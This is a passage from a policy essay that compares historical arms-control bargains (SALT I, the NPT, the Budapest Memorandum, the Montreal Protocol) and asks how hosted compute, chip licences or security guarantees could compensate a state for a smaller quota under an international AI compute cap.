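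The United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty set equal limits on missile defences. The Interim Agreement, which was to last five years, froze the number of long-range missile launchers, counting both silos on land and launch tubes in submarines. It allowed the Soviet Union about 2,358 launchers and the United States 1,710. The Americans accepted about 73 per cent of the Soviet total, only slightly more than the proportion Japan had demanded in 1921.

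Launchers were a poor measure of strength, and most of what the agreement left out favoured the Americans. They had roughly three times as many long-range bombers as the Soviet Union and more than twice as many strategic warheads, and they had begun to fit missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. The agreement also left out American aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory, which Soviet negotiators had wanted to count. The freeze did not interrupt any large American building programme, because the United States had no plans to add launchers in the next few years, while the Soviet Union was adding them quickly.

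According to Fearon, the hardest questions were which missiles to count, what relative levels to set, and how many defensive systems each side could have and where. Cheating was a smaller worry because reconnaissance satellites let each side check compliance without inspectors on the ground. The delegates at Washington had likewise argued about whether to count unfinished ships.

Both governments found it easier to sign because each could see itself as the one receiving compensation. For the Americans, bombers and extra warheads made up for having fewer launchers. For the Soviet leaders, extra launchers made up for American aircraft in Europe and for British and French nuclear forces, which the agreement also left out.

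The American advantage in warheads did not last, because the Soviet Union had not promised to preserve it. The Soviet Union tested its own multiple warheads in 1973 and began to deploy them two years later, without breaking any rule. Its missiles were mostly larger than the American ones and could carry more. American planners had also looked for lawful ways to reduce the value of the base freeze after 1922, but they took much longer to succeed.

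The unequal launcher totals drew opposition in Washington well before the Soviet Union caught up. Senator Henry Jackson objected that the agreement gave the Soviet Union superiority, and in September 1972 Congress approved it with his amendment, which asked the President to seek a future treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. In November 1974 President Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, including up to 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads. The SALT II treaty of 1979 also set equal totals, though the Senate never approved it.

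American leaders had a reasonable military case for accepting the lower launcher limit, but it required listeners to compare different types of weapon, while Jackson needed only to compare two totals. Kato Tomosaburo had faced the same disadvantage when he defended the base freeze. SALT I suggests that an offset can be enough to secure a first agreement and still leave legislators determined to have equality in the next one.

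### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is more unequal than any naval ratio. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons, and every other party had to forgo them. The non-nuclear states also accepted inspections of their nuclear materials by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, Article IV recognised a right to peaceful nuclear energy and promised "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI committed all parties to negotiate on disarmament.

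Civil nuclear technology suited an exchange because the exporting countries wanted to sell reactors and many others wanted to buy them. Article IV also addressed the fear in countries with large industries, such as West Germany and Japan, that inspections would put their nuclear companies at a commercial disadvantage. President Johnson tried to reassure them in December 1967 by offering to accept the same inspections at American civil facilities.

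But a power station cannot deter an attack, so Article IV did not offset the loss of security that some states expected from giving up the bomb. Sharing the technology could also make the limit harder to enforce, because plants that produce or reprocess reactor fuel can produce material for weapons. India, which never joined the treaty, took the plutonium for its 1974 test from a research reactor that Canada had supplied.

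The exporting countries then tightened their controls on sensitive technology, which reduced what treaty members could buy. In 2008 they exempted India from the rule that a customer must accept inspections of all its nuclear activities. India, which was outside the treaty, could now get much of what Article IV had offered as a reward for joining. States have little reason to accept a limit in exchange for a reward they can get without it.

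The nuclear powers tried to address the security problem separately. In June 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain said they would seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened a non-nuclear party with nuclear weapons. Each of them could veto that action. In 1978 the same three governments declared, with various exceptions, that they would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear parties. Such promises not to attack or threaten a state are called negative security assurances.

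All five nuclear powers issued assurances in April 1995, a month before the parties decided to extend the treaty indefinitely. The treaty had provided for a decision after 25 years, and the parties could have chosen another fixed term. By agreeing to make it permanent, the non-nuclear states gave up the chance to refuse a later renewal if the nuclear powers neglected their promises.

About 190 states belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) compares how several treaties provide for their own end and finds that only North Korea has used this treaty's right of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in 1993, reversed the decision before it took effect, and then withdrew in 2003. Many other parties do not recognise the withdrawal.

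Between those two dates, North Korea also accepted a side-payment. Under an agreement of October 1994, it froze its plutonium programme, and the United States promised to arrange two power reactors and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. The oil came, sometimes late, but the reactors fell years behind schedule. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea restarted its reactor within a few months and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Delivering the aid in instalments had limited what each side could lose if the other cheated, but it also allowed the arrangement to collapse within one winter.

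The treaty's wide membership is weak evidence that states agreed to it because of Article IV. Most members could not realistically have built a bomb, so they gave up little by accepting the limit, and they gained if their neighbours accepted it too. West Germany and Japan could have built weapons, but they also had American protection, which addressed their security more directly than access to reactors did.

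### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Russia kept control of the launch codes, and Ukraine would have had to spend heavily to maintain the warheads and make them usable without Russia. So Ukraine gave up less than an independent nuclear force, but it physically held the weapons and had engineers who had built Soviet missiles.

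Ukraine's compensation came in two agreements. In January 1994 Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia for dismantling and receive fuel for its nuclear power stations in return. In the first ten months, Ukraine was to ship at least 200 warheads and Russia was to supply fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. The United States advanced Russia $60 million towards the cost and promised Ukraine at least $175 million to help it disarm.

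The Budapest Memorandum followed on 5 December 1994, when Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use force or economic pressure against it. They also promised to seek Security Council action if anyone attacked it with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. Ukraine had wanted guarantees, but American officials would offer only "assurances", because they did not want to imply a duty to defend it.

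The exchange of warheads for fuel worked well because each side could see what the other had delivered and hold back its next shipment if something went wrong. By June 1996 the last warheads had left for Russia. The security promise had to last for decades afterwards, when Ukraine had nothing left to withhold. Russia broke it by seizing Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

Ukraine had given up its warheads by 1996, but much of what it was promised in return still depended on Russia's conduct. Russia was both the neighbour most likely to attack and the recipient of the warheads, so Ukraine's compliance made it less risky for Russia to break its promise. The Budapest Memorandum set no penalty for a breach, and Russia could veto any action by the Security Council. The United States and Britain later sent Ukraine weapons and money, but the memorandum did not require them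 to.

Ukraine may still have had good reasons to sign. It was poor in 1994, and keeping the warheads would have put the Western support it needed at risk. It received the fuel and much of the money. If keeping the warheads was already unattractive, Ukraine could reasonably have signed while believing that the Russian promise had well under a 71 per cent chance of lasting. The outcome is strong evidence against relying on a rival's promise for protection, but weaker evidence that Ukraine would have been safer if it had refused.

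### The Montreal Protocol

Governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to cut production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), coolants and aerosol propellants that damaged the ozone layer. Poorer states that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year could delay their cuts by ten years. China and India still stayed out. Their people used few CFCs but wanted refrigerators, and richer countries had caused most of the damage.

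In London in 1990, the parties improved their offer by agreeing on terms for transferring substitute technology and creating a Multilateral Fund to pay poorer states the extra cost of switching. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, probably because the new terms made joining better for them than staying out.

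The fund fits Kapstein's account well. Poorer governments cared most about growth, while richer ones cared more about the ozone layer and its effects on health. The payments were small compared with what the donors stood to gain, since growing use of ozone-depleting chemicals in China and India could have cancelled out much of the donors' reductions. Donors renewed the fund every three years, and recipient countries held half the seats on the committee that approved its spending. The main harm from the limit was having to pay for new equipment and processes, which money could cover directly.

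The parties also restricted trade in CFCs with states that stayed outside, so a country could not easily refuse the limit, benefit from others' restraint and keep selling the chemicals to members. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a finding that treaties have worked better when they deal with trade or finance and include enforcement. The protocol combined payments with a trade penalty, so its wide membership cannot be attributed to the fund alone.

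*Who will win the ozone game*, a game-theory analysis of the protocol, is more critical. It argues that poorer states could have obtained more if they had fully used their bargaining position, and that the ten-year delay made the agreement less stable. One possible reason is that a state could build more CFC factories during the delay and then face a larger loss when its limit began.

The agreement still held. By 2010 poorer countries had ended nearly all their reported production and use of CFCs, and donors had given the fund billions of dollars. Emissions of one CFC rose after 2012, and scientists later traced part of the rise to eastern China, which suggests that some factories had broken the ban. Climate payments have a worse record. According to Princeton SPIA, industrial countries have paid poorer ones billions less than they promised. Replacing fossil fuels costs far more than replacing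 CFCs, so donors have more reason to underpay and recipients have more reason to doubt their promises.

### Comparing the cases

The table applies the four conditions to these agreements and the 1922 freeze. The entries are judgements, and several could reasonably be different.

| Case and limit | Compensation | Worth more to the receiver than to the giver? | Offset the harm? | Hard to withdraw? | Defensible at home? | Outcome |
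|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922: Japan has 60 per cent of American capital-ship tonnage | Freeze on bases in much of the western Pacific | Probably | Partly | Partly; the ratio and the freeze ended together | At first, but its opponents later controlled the navy | Lasted until the end of 1936 |
| SALT I, 1972: the United States has 73 per cent of Soviet launchers | Bombers, warheads and aircraft in Europe left uncounted | Probably | Yes, at first | No; the Soviet Union could lawfully add warheads | Only for one agreement | Equal ceilings in later talks |
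| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968: most states have no nuclear weapons | Civil technology and, separately, security assurances | Yes, for technology | For industry more than for security | No; exporters later tightened controls | In most countries | About 190 parties; four nuclear-armed states outside or withdrawn |
| Ukraine, 1994: no nuclear weapons | Fuel, money and security assurances | Yes | The cost of disarming, but not the loss of security | Fuel came in instalments; the assurances had no penalty | Yes, in 1994 | Warheads gone by 1996; Russia attacked in 2014 and 2022 |
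| Montreal Protocol, 1987 and 1990: poorer states phase out CFCs | A fund, technology and a ten-year delay | Yes | Yes | Fairly; donors renewed the fund regularly and recipients shared control | Yes | China and India joined; CFC use almost ended |

Compensation worked best in the ozone case, where money could cover the cost of the limit. The security cases were harder because the compensated country had to rely on its rivals' future behaviour. The 1922 freeze dealt with this problem better than the Budapest assurances did. The United States could not build a fleet base at Guam in secret or in a few weeks, so Japan would have had time to respond to a breach. Ukraine had no such warning in 2014, when Russian troops took control of Crimea within days.

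Unlike Ukraine, which could not recover its warheads, Japan could also have answered a breach by ending the ratio along with the freeze and rebuilding its fleet, even if slowly. Russia linked two treaties more loosely in June 2002. The day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have cut its long-range nuclear forces.

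Finke, by contrast, would leave a withdrawal clause out of an AI agreement if no outside state could catch up with its members. His reasons include that the Washington naval treaty was relatively successful and that the exit clauses of the ABM and Non-Proliferation treaties caused disputes. But the Washington treaty had an exit clause too, and Japan used it. Without that clause, Japan would have had less protection if the Americans had fortified Guam, and might have asked for a higher ratio or stronger guarantees before it signed.

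Five cases are too few to show which of the four conditions matters most. Anyone judging whether the compensation was adequate also already knows how each case ended. Knowing that the Budapest assurances had failed by 2022, for example, makes it hard to judge what chance of success a careful Ukrainian official should have given them in 1994. Each outcome also had several causes. Japan feared a building race, Ukraine was short of money, and states that rejected the Montreal Protocol faced trade restrictions. Any of these pressures might have secured consent with a smaller side-payment or none.

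Signed treaties are also a biased sample. Fearon points out that states do not bargain seriously over agreements they expect to be unenforceable, so such cases rarely appear in the record of negotiations. Failed offers of compensation are also easy to miss because they left no treaty to study.

A better test would compare successful and failed negotiations, with and without side-payments. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work*, found that beyond a few case studies, there was no direct and systematic evidence that linking issues made agreement more likely. He began to fill this gap by adding data on failed alliance talks to an existing treaty database. In data of this kind, offers of trade cooperation made states more likely to form alliances between 1860 and 1945, but not between 1815 and 1859. These states, however, wanted to fight on the same side, whereas an arms limit usually requires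 agreement between rivals.

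## Access to computing as compensation for a smaller compute quota

A state that accepts a smaller compute quota will have fewer chips of its own, so the obvious compensation is access to someone else's. The state with the larger quota could lend it capacity in data centres that the lender controls (hosted compute), supply extra chips under licence, or let it use advanced AI models. Published plans for capping AI compute contain little about such a trade, mainly because most set the same limit for every state.

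### One ceiling for every state

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft of a plan of this kind. It would have banned any AI system trained with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs, and regulated systems above 10^21. Every state would have had the same ceiling, and the parties would have met in Geneva at least once a year to revise it. Only one sentence of the draft deals with compensation, and in it the parties promise to work in good faith to spread the benefits of safe AI globally. The draft does not specify which states would owe anything, or to whom.

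Later authors disagreed about how high to set the compute ceiling. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed treaty proposals and found initial thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, but each proposal applied the same threshold to all states.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt work on superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) would have to be in a monitored facility. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, could also limit the world's yearly production of AI chips, but the draft does not divide that production among countries.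 It cites the Washington naval treaty as a precedent for setting limits below existing levels and for exchanging inventories, but does not mention the 5:5:3 ratio or the base freeze.

The same ceiling can apply to very unequal states because it limits the size of a training run, not the number of chips a country owns. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while a million would take less than 20 minutes if they could all work on one run. Countries with one million and ten million chips would therefore face the same limit on their largest new model. The Five-Power Treaty similarly set the same 35,000-ton limit on a single battleship for all five navies. The treaty's ratio was a separate limit on whole fleets, and the 2025 draft has no equivalent.

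States would remain unequal under an equal ceiling because they could keep using models they had trained before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP of training compute. A latecomer could not use as much compute to train a rival model, and the draft would let it use the existing ones only if their owners agreed. Owners have published many of these models, which reduces the latecomer's disadvantage but does not remove it. Scher and colleagues list giving up the American lead in AI as a drawback of their plan. The draft would stop the United States from extending that lead but would preserve part of it, much as Article XIX preserved the forts that stood on the day of signing.

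The draft would also make it hard for a country that lags in chipmaking to catch up. It restricts research into better AI chips and ways of making them. Parties could normally sell chips to one another, but a sale of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of every member of the Executive Council. China and the United States could each veto the other's purchases, but the veto is worth less to the country that needs the equipment more.

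In return, members could own, make and buy AI chips under monitoring, while exporters would normally refuse to supply non-members. Scher and colleagues call this a positive incentive to join. But for a country that already has chips, it is mostly a promise that others will not take away what it has now. Like Nixon's offer to return Okinawa, this could be compensation or a threat. A country with few chips might gain more, particularly if states pooled resources. Scher and colleagues suggest this for an early stage, so that states need not run their own AI programmes, but they do not say how large the pool would be or who would control it.

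The 2025 agreement's exit terms would weaken any such compensation. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or place them under the control of the remaining powers. Japan could leave the naval treaty and keep its fleet and shipyards, but a member of the 2025 agreement that did not receive its promised access would have to give up the computing power it still had in order to leave.

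*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to proposing national shares. Under its plan, countries or blocs would set production quotas for their own chipmakers and coordinate these quotas through an international agreement or an alliance of producers. Export controls would then limit how many chips each buyer could have. Its examples of producers are the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. China is not among them, so it might have to accept a buyer's quota set by others.

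They do not give a formula for the quotas. One of their models is the American system for controlled drugs, in which the government sets yearly production according to expected legitimate use. For compute, this would mean deciding how much each state legitimately needs, and Hughes refused to argue about need when it came to battleships. Another model is an American law of 1933 that paid farmers to grow less, but any similar payment for chips would go to manufacturers, not to states with small quotas. The nearest thing to compensation for those states is the suggestion, taken from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that they could accept limits on dangerous capabilities in exchange for safe access to useful ones.

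*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals, of which only the two from 2025 included caps on chip production. The comparison covers technical feasibility but not commercial or sovereignty disputes, so it does not examine whether an unequal quota would be acceptable.

### How large a gap there is to cover

Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, attributed 1.12 million (about 5.5 per cent of the total) to China, and assigned the remaining 3.36 million to smaller and unknown owners. The count includes no American total, but if American owners had between 70 and 90 per cent of the chips, China had about six to eight for every hundred American ones.

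Konstantin Pilz and colleagues published a less lopsided estimate earlier, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). They found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in their data and China about 15 per cent, or 20 units for every 100 American ones. Their data covered only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers. They also measured performance by location, whereas the later estimate counted chips by owner. Location and ownership figures can differ a great deal when companies rent data centres abroad.

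Negotiators would therefore have to agree on what counts as existing strength before discussing a ratio. In 1921 the delegations disagreed over unfinished battleships. Data centres under construction would raise the same problem, as would Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries. Epoch AI could not assign 3.36 million chips to a major owner or to China, three times as many as it attributed to China. If about half of them turned out to be Chinese, China's figure would rise by roughly ten percentage points, the same difference that Japan and the United States argued over.

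On any of these estimates, the gap is much wider than it was in 1921, when Japan estimated it had 70 per cent of American naval strength and accepted 60. A quota based on present holdings might give China between 6 and 20 per cent of the American figure. If China wanted 70, compensation would have to make up for a shortfall of at least 50 percentage points. A quota of 60 would let China at least triple its compute while American compute stayed the same, so the United States might ask for compensation instead.

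### Schemes for sharing the benefits

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis and colleagues at GovAI, a British research institute, describes three ways countries that lead in AI could share the gains. The leading countries could share resources such as compute, give others access to AI systems, or share the money that AI earns.

Money, access to a finished AI system and access to compute would each compensate for a different loss. Money could make up for lost business but would not help a government that wanted chips for its intelligence service. Access to a finished system would help a hospital or a software company, though the system's owner would still decide what it could do. Because the recipient can choose how to use compute, it is the closest replacement for a smaller quota and also the option that worries the lender most.

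Cullen O'Keefe proposed a more explicit bargain in *Chips for Peace* (2024), a Lawfare article whose title echoes President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. The United States and its allies would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries, and keep the necessary hardware from states that might undermine these rules. A country without an AI industry could gain a good deal from joining and, like most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would give up little.

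Such a bargain suits China much less well. China already has its own AI companies and an emerging chip industry, and the United States sees it as a rival and has tried to restrict its access to hardware. Benefit-sharing could therefore bring many smaller countries into an agreement without persuading China, the state whose consent matters most besides the United States.

### American chip exports since January 2025

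In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that came closer to setting national compute quotas than any of the treaty drafts. Eighteen close allies could import advanced AI chips with few limits, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could import almost none. The rule capped most other countries at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through the end of 2027. A government could double its cap by signing an arrangement with Washington on export controls and technology security.

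This was almost the reverse of compensating a state for a smaller quota. The United States controlled the supply and set the caps without asking other governments to agree to them. Those governments could then offer security promises in return for more chips. The rule does show that a large supplier can obtain commitments from other governments by offering to raise their caps.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. One reason it gave was that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. More chips would not have removed that insult, and Kato Kanji had objected to the naval ratio partly on similar grounds. The rescission also removed the cap that a government might have spent the spring negotiating to raise.

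The Trump administration preferred separate deals. That same week it announced a plan with the United Arab Emirates for a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the country could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with about a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there. The Emirates promised to align its security rules with American ones and to invest in American data centres at least as large as its own. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions.

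Both sides valued what they received. The Gulf states had money and energy but needed chips, and American companies wanted customers and sites for data centres. But these licences came six months after the announcement and covered far fewer chips than the reported plan. Each further shipment would also need American officials' approval.

China's access to American chips was less predictable. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with American limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the American government began requiring a licence to sell it there, which stopped sales, but in July the government told Nvidia it would grant licences. Nvidia then agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25 per cent.

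In January 2026 the Commerce Department published terms for the H200 that limited China to half as many of the chips as Nvidia sold to American customers. This 10:5 ratio was a little below the 10:6 that Hughes offered Japan, though it applied only to sales of one type of chip and not to all the chips the two countries owned. China had not agreed to it, and the United States could change it without consulting anyone.

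Chinese officials had reservations about the chips. In July 2025, soon after the United States reopened H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained ways to track it or shut it down remotely. Nvidia said it did not. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had been told not to let the H200 into the country. Later that month it reported that Beijing had approved some purchases by large technology companies.

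This caution was reasonable even if the chips were safe. Each purchase would help a Chinese AI company but take an order from Huawei or another domestic chipmaker. The seller had also just shown that it could stop deliveries at short notice, and a buyer that expects another interruption may prefer a worse chip made at home. American chips offered as compensation would then be worth less to China than their performance suggests, especially if accepting them slowed its own chip industry.

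A host could withdraw hosted compute more easily than these sales suggest. When the United States stopped H20 exports in April 2025, Chinese companies kept the chips they had already bought. A country that rented the same capacity in an American data centre could have lost all of it at once.

They also took place without a cap on total compute. An American company that sells a chip abroad can normally build another for a customer at home, so exports bring in money and barely reduce the computing power available to the United States. Under a binding cap, the United States could not itself use any compute it lent to another state. Access to chips might therefore be a larger concession under the agreement it was meant to secure than it appears to be today.

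### What ten units of quota would cost

For example, one state might have a quota of 100 units of compute and another a quota of 60, but the second wants the equivalent of 70. The first state could offer the second 10 units of hosted compute for five years.

Suppose that only half of the smaller state's uses can run abroad, since it would not put military planning or secret intelligence on a rival's machines. As a rough measure, a unit of computing hosted by the larger state is then worth half a unit at home. Suppose also that access is certain in the first year, and that each year afterwards there is a 20 per cent chance that the larger state cuts it off for good. Over five years, the chance that the smaller state still has access is 100, 80, 64, 51 and 41 per cent, an average of about 67 per cent. A hosted unit is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.67, or about a third of a unit of quota, so the smaller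 state needs about 30 hosted units to replace 10 units of quota.

If these 30 units come out of the larger state's 100, that state keeps 70 and the smaller state uses 90, including its own 60. A government that had insisted on a ratio of 100:60 would find this hard to defend at home. It would do better to transfer 10 units of quota outright, leaving it with 90 and the other state with 70.

The larger state might still prefer to lend because it could see what the borrower was doing and stop lending if the borrower cheated. But because access could be withdrawn, the smaller state would need 30 units instead of the 20 it would need if access were certain for all five years. The larger state would thus tie up ten more units to keep a power it might never use.

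Finding the 30 units elsewhere would avoid reducing the larger state's share, but would increase total compute by almost a fifth, from 160 units to 190. If the agreement was meant to limit dangerous AI, other parties would have reason to object.

The estimate of 30 is probably too high if the smaller state can rearrange its work. It could send ordinary commercial work abroad and use the freed capacity at home for secret work. Half of 70 is 35, so it would have more than enough suitable work to fill the hosted machines. Each hosted unit would then be worth a full unit for as long as access lasted, so the state would need only about 15 and the larger state would keep 85. This trade is much more plausible for a state that can divide its work neatly.

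Over ten years, however, the average chance of still having access falls to about 45 per cent, and the original estimate rises from 30 units to 45. Even if access is adequate on average, extra capacity in the first year may not help a state that loses access in the fourth, just when relations with its rival are worst. A cautious government might therefore want more than 30 units, or refuse to count revocable access at all.

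A borrower that trains a model on hosted chips and takes a copy home can keep using the model after losing access to the chips, whereas a damaged battleship gained nothing from a dry dock it could no longer reach. The lender could prevent this with what Al Ramiah and colleagues call model locking, in which the chips encrypt a trained model so that nobody can use it elsewhere without a key. Whether the borrower can take its models home might therefore matter as much as the number of chips it can use.

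The calculation also shows that hosted compute might settle a dispute over the last ten points of a ratio but could do little about the present gap between America and China. To bring the smaller state from 20 units to the equivalent of 70, the larger state would have to host 150 units at the first rate, which is more than it owns. At the more favourable rate, it would have to host about 75 and would keep 25 for itself.

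### Pools, local chips and access to models

The larger state could offer access in other ways, which would change what the smaller state could use the computing for and its risk of losing access. The figures below are assumptions for comparison and use the first method of valuing a hosted unit. In each case, the risk of being cut off begins after the first year.

| Form of access over five years | Share of uses it can serve | Yearly risk of cut-off | Units needed to replace 10 of quota |
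|---|---|---|---|
| Compute hosted by the larger state | 50% | 20% | 30 |
| Jointly held pool | 50% | 5% | 22 |
| Chips on the smaller state's soil that need foreign licences | 80% | 20% | 19 |
| Access to models alone | 25% | 20% | 59 |

A jointly held pool would protect the smaller state only if the larger one could not close it alone. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the Executive Council acts by consensus. If access continued until every member agreed to stop it, a smaller state with a seat could block its own exclusion, but if the council had to approve access each year, any member could end it by withholding consent. A state without a seat could not block its exclusion under either rule.

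Location matters too, because the host country could seize the machines whatever the agreement said. Scher and colleagues suggest discouraging withdrawal by placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if a party withdrew. A neutral host could also make it harder for the larger state to take back a pool, but both states would have to trust the host.

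Scholefield and colleagues describe several treaty proposals under which only an international laboratory could train models above a second threshold. Its members would share in research too dangerous for any of them to do separately. Membership would not give a smaller state spare computing capacity for its own purposes, so it could replace only part of a larger national quota.

If the chips were on the recipient's soil, its data would stay at home and it could use the chips for more of its sensitive work. The lender could still control them through licences. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a system, which works without an internet connection, in which each licence allows a chip a set number of calculations. Once the chip has used them up, it stops or slows down until its operator obtains a new licence. Manufacturers could add a basic version to existing chips through a software update,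 but a well-equipped state might tamper with it or forge licences. A more secure version, with each chip in a sealed case alongside a second processor that supervises it, would need several more years of development.

The lender would want a lock that nobody could break, while the recipient would fear that the lender could switch off its computers in a crisis. Chinese regulators suspected that the H20 chip could be switched off in this way. Scher and colleagues suggest locks that need approval from several countries. The recipient would be better served by licences that renewed automatically unless several countries objected, because no single government could then stop its chips. The agreement would also have to specify whose quota the chips counted towards, since they would be in one state while another controlled part of their use.

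The lender would give up least by offering access to models alone. The recipient would send questions to a foreign company's system and receive answers, without choosing how to train the model or seeing how it worked. That might suit a government that wanted better public services, but it would do little for one that feared its rival's military use of AI, because the company could read sensitive requests, refuse some of them, and close the account within minutes.

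Unlike access, a copy of the model itself could not be taken back. The recipient would have a lasting benefit, but the lender could no longer threaten withdrawal to make the recipient keep to its quota, and copies might spread to other countries. A copy could also be worth more under a strict cap than it is now, when models soon fall behind newer ones. If an agreement stopped larger training runs and most research into better methods, an existing model might stay near the frontier for years.

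Automatic quota increases could make revocable access safer for the smaller state. In the first version of the example, suppose that the smaller state's quota rose by 10 units one year after the larger state cut off its access. The smaller state would then need about 24 hosted units instead of 30, and the larger state would have less reason to break the agreement. The naval treaty gave Japan a rougher form of this protection, because a single notice of termination ended both the base freeze and the ratio.

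But permission to own more chips helps a state only if it can get them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. A rival that cut off hosted compute would probably try to cut off chip sales as well. The smaller state could therefore rely on a higher quota only if it could make enough chips at home or had a supplier that its rival could not influence. This gives it a strong reason to build its own chip industry before it accepts anyone else's chips as compensation.

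## Security guarantees as compensation for a smaller compute quota

At the Washington Conference, Japan asked the United States not to build the bases that would let American battleships fight near Japan. A state with a small compute quota might likewise care more about limiting what a rival could do with its chips than about using those chips itself. Scher and colleagues suggest offering "security", as well as access to AI infrastructure, to bring reluctant states into their proposed agreement. But their coalition would also disrupt forbidden AI projects elsewhere if necessary, so part of that security might be protection from the coalition itself.

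A promise compensates a state for a smaller quota only if it addresses something that state fears. The table matches four likely fears with promises. Its judgements about checking assume that inspectors can enter large data centres but cannot read secret work.

| Fear | Promise that would answer it | Could the smaller state check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | A pledge not to attack, with a way to report accidents | Poorly; tracing an attack takes time and the accused can deny it |
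| A military lead built on AI | Restraint in military computing, or in forces near the smaller state | Poorly for computing; fairly well for bases and large weapons |
| Sabotage of its data centres | A pledge not to attack listed sites | Well for bombing; poorly for covert sabotage |
| Exclusion from later gains | A larger share when the limits rise, with a right to leave if this does not happen | Well; a state knows what quota it has received |

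The fear of exclusion is the easiest to address in a treaty. Finke expects that an agreement would raise its compute limit in stages as AI development becomes safer. If quotas of 100 and 60 units both doubled, the gap between them would grow from 40 units to 80. If the two states instead divided the extra 160 units equally, they would have 180 and 140, and the smaller quota would rise from 60 to 78 per cent of the larger. A larger state that promised this would give up nothing until the limit rose, but it would also have time to change its mind.

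### Restraint in military computing

The base freeze left the American fleet at its full size but made it less useful near Japan. A limit on military computing would work similarly. Suppose one state has a quota of 100 units and another 60, and each promises to use no more than 40 for military purposes. Their military computing would then be equal, which is better for the smaller state than a ratio of 70 per cent. The larger state would keep its advantage in commerce and science.

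Inspectors would struggle to confirm that both states were keeping this promise. Koopmanschap and Barten list methods from published proposals for monitoring data centres, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of work the operator has declared. Such methods can reveal how much computing a site does. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to start by distinguishing training new models from using existing ones. Neither the amount nor the type of computing reveals its purpose, since a model that plans deliveries for a shop can also plan them for an army. An inspector who repeated the work might learn its purpose, but few armed forces would let a rival do that.

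The larger state could also break its promise within hours by switching its 60 civilian units to military work, much faster than the United States could have fortified Guam. The smaller state would have 100 per cent of its rival's military computing while the promise held and 60 per cent once it failed. The promise would need only a one-in-four chance of surviving the start of a war to give the smaller state an average ratio of 70 per cent, but a cautious general staff would plan for the promise to fail.

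A ban on training certain military models might last a little longer under pressure, because a state that broke it would still need to collect data, train the model and test it. But at the speed Scher and colleagues estimate for a million H100 chips, a training run 100 times above their ceiling would take only about a day and a half, if all the chips could work on it together.

### Whether distance could still protect anyone

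An American fleet steaming at 14 knots needed about ten days to get from Honolulu to Yokohama, and it lost strength on the way. A signal from California reaches China in less than a tenth of a second, and distance does not weaken a cyberattack. A promise to keep American data centres out of the western Pacific would therefore do almost nothing for China's security.

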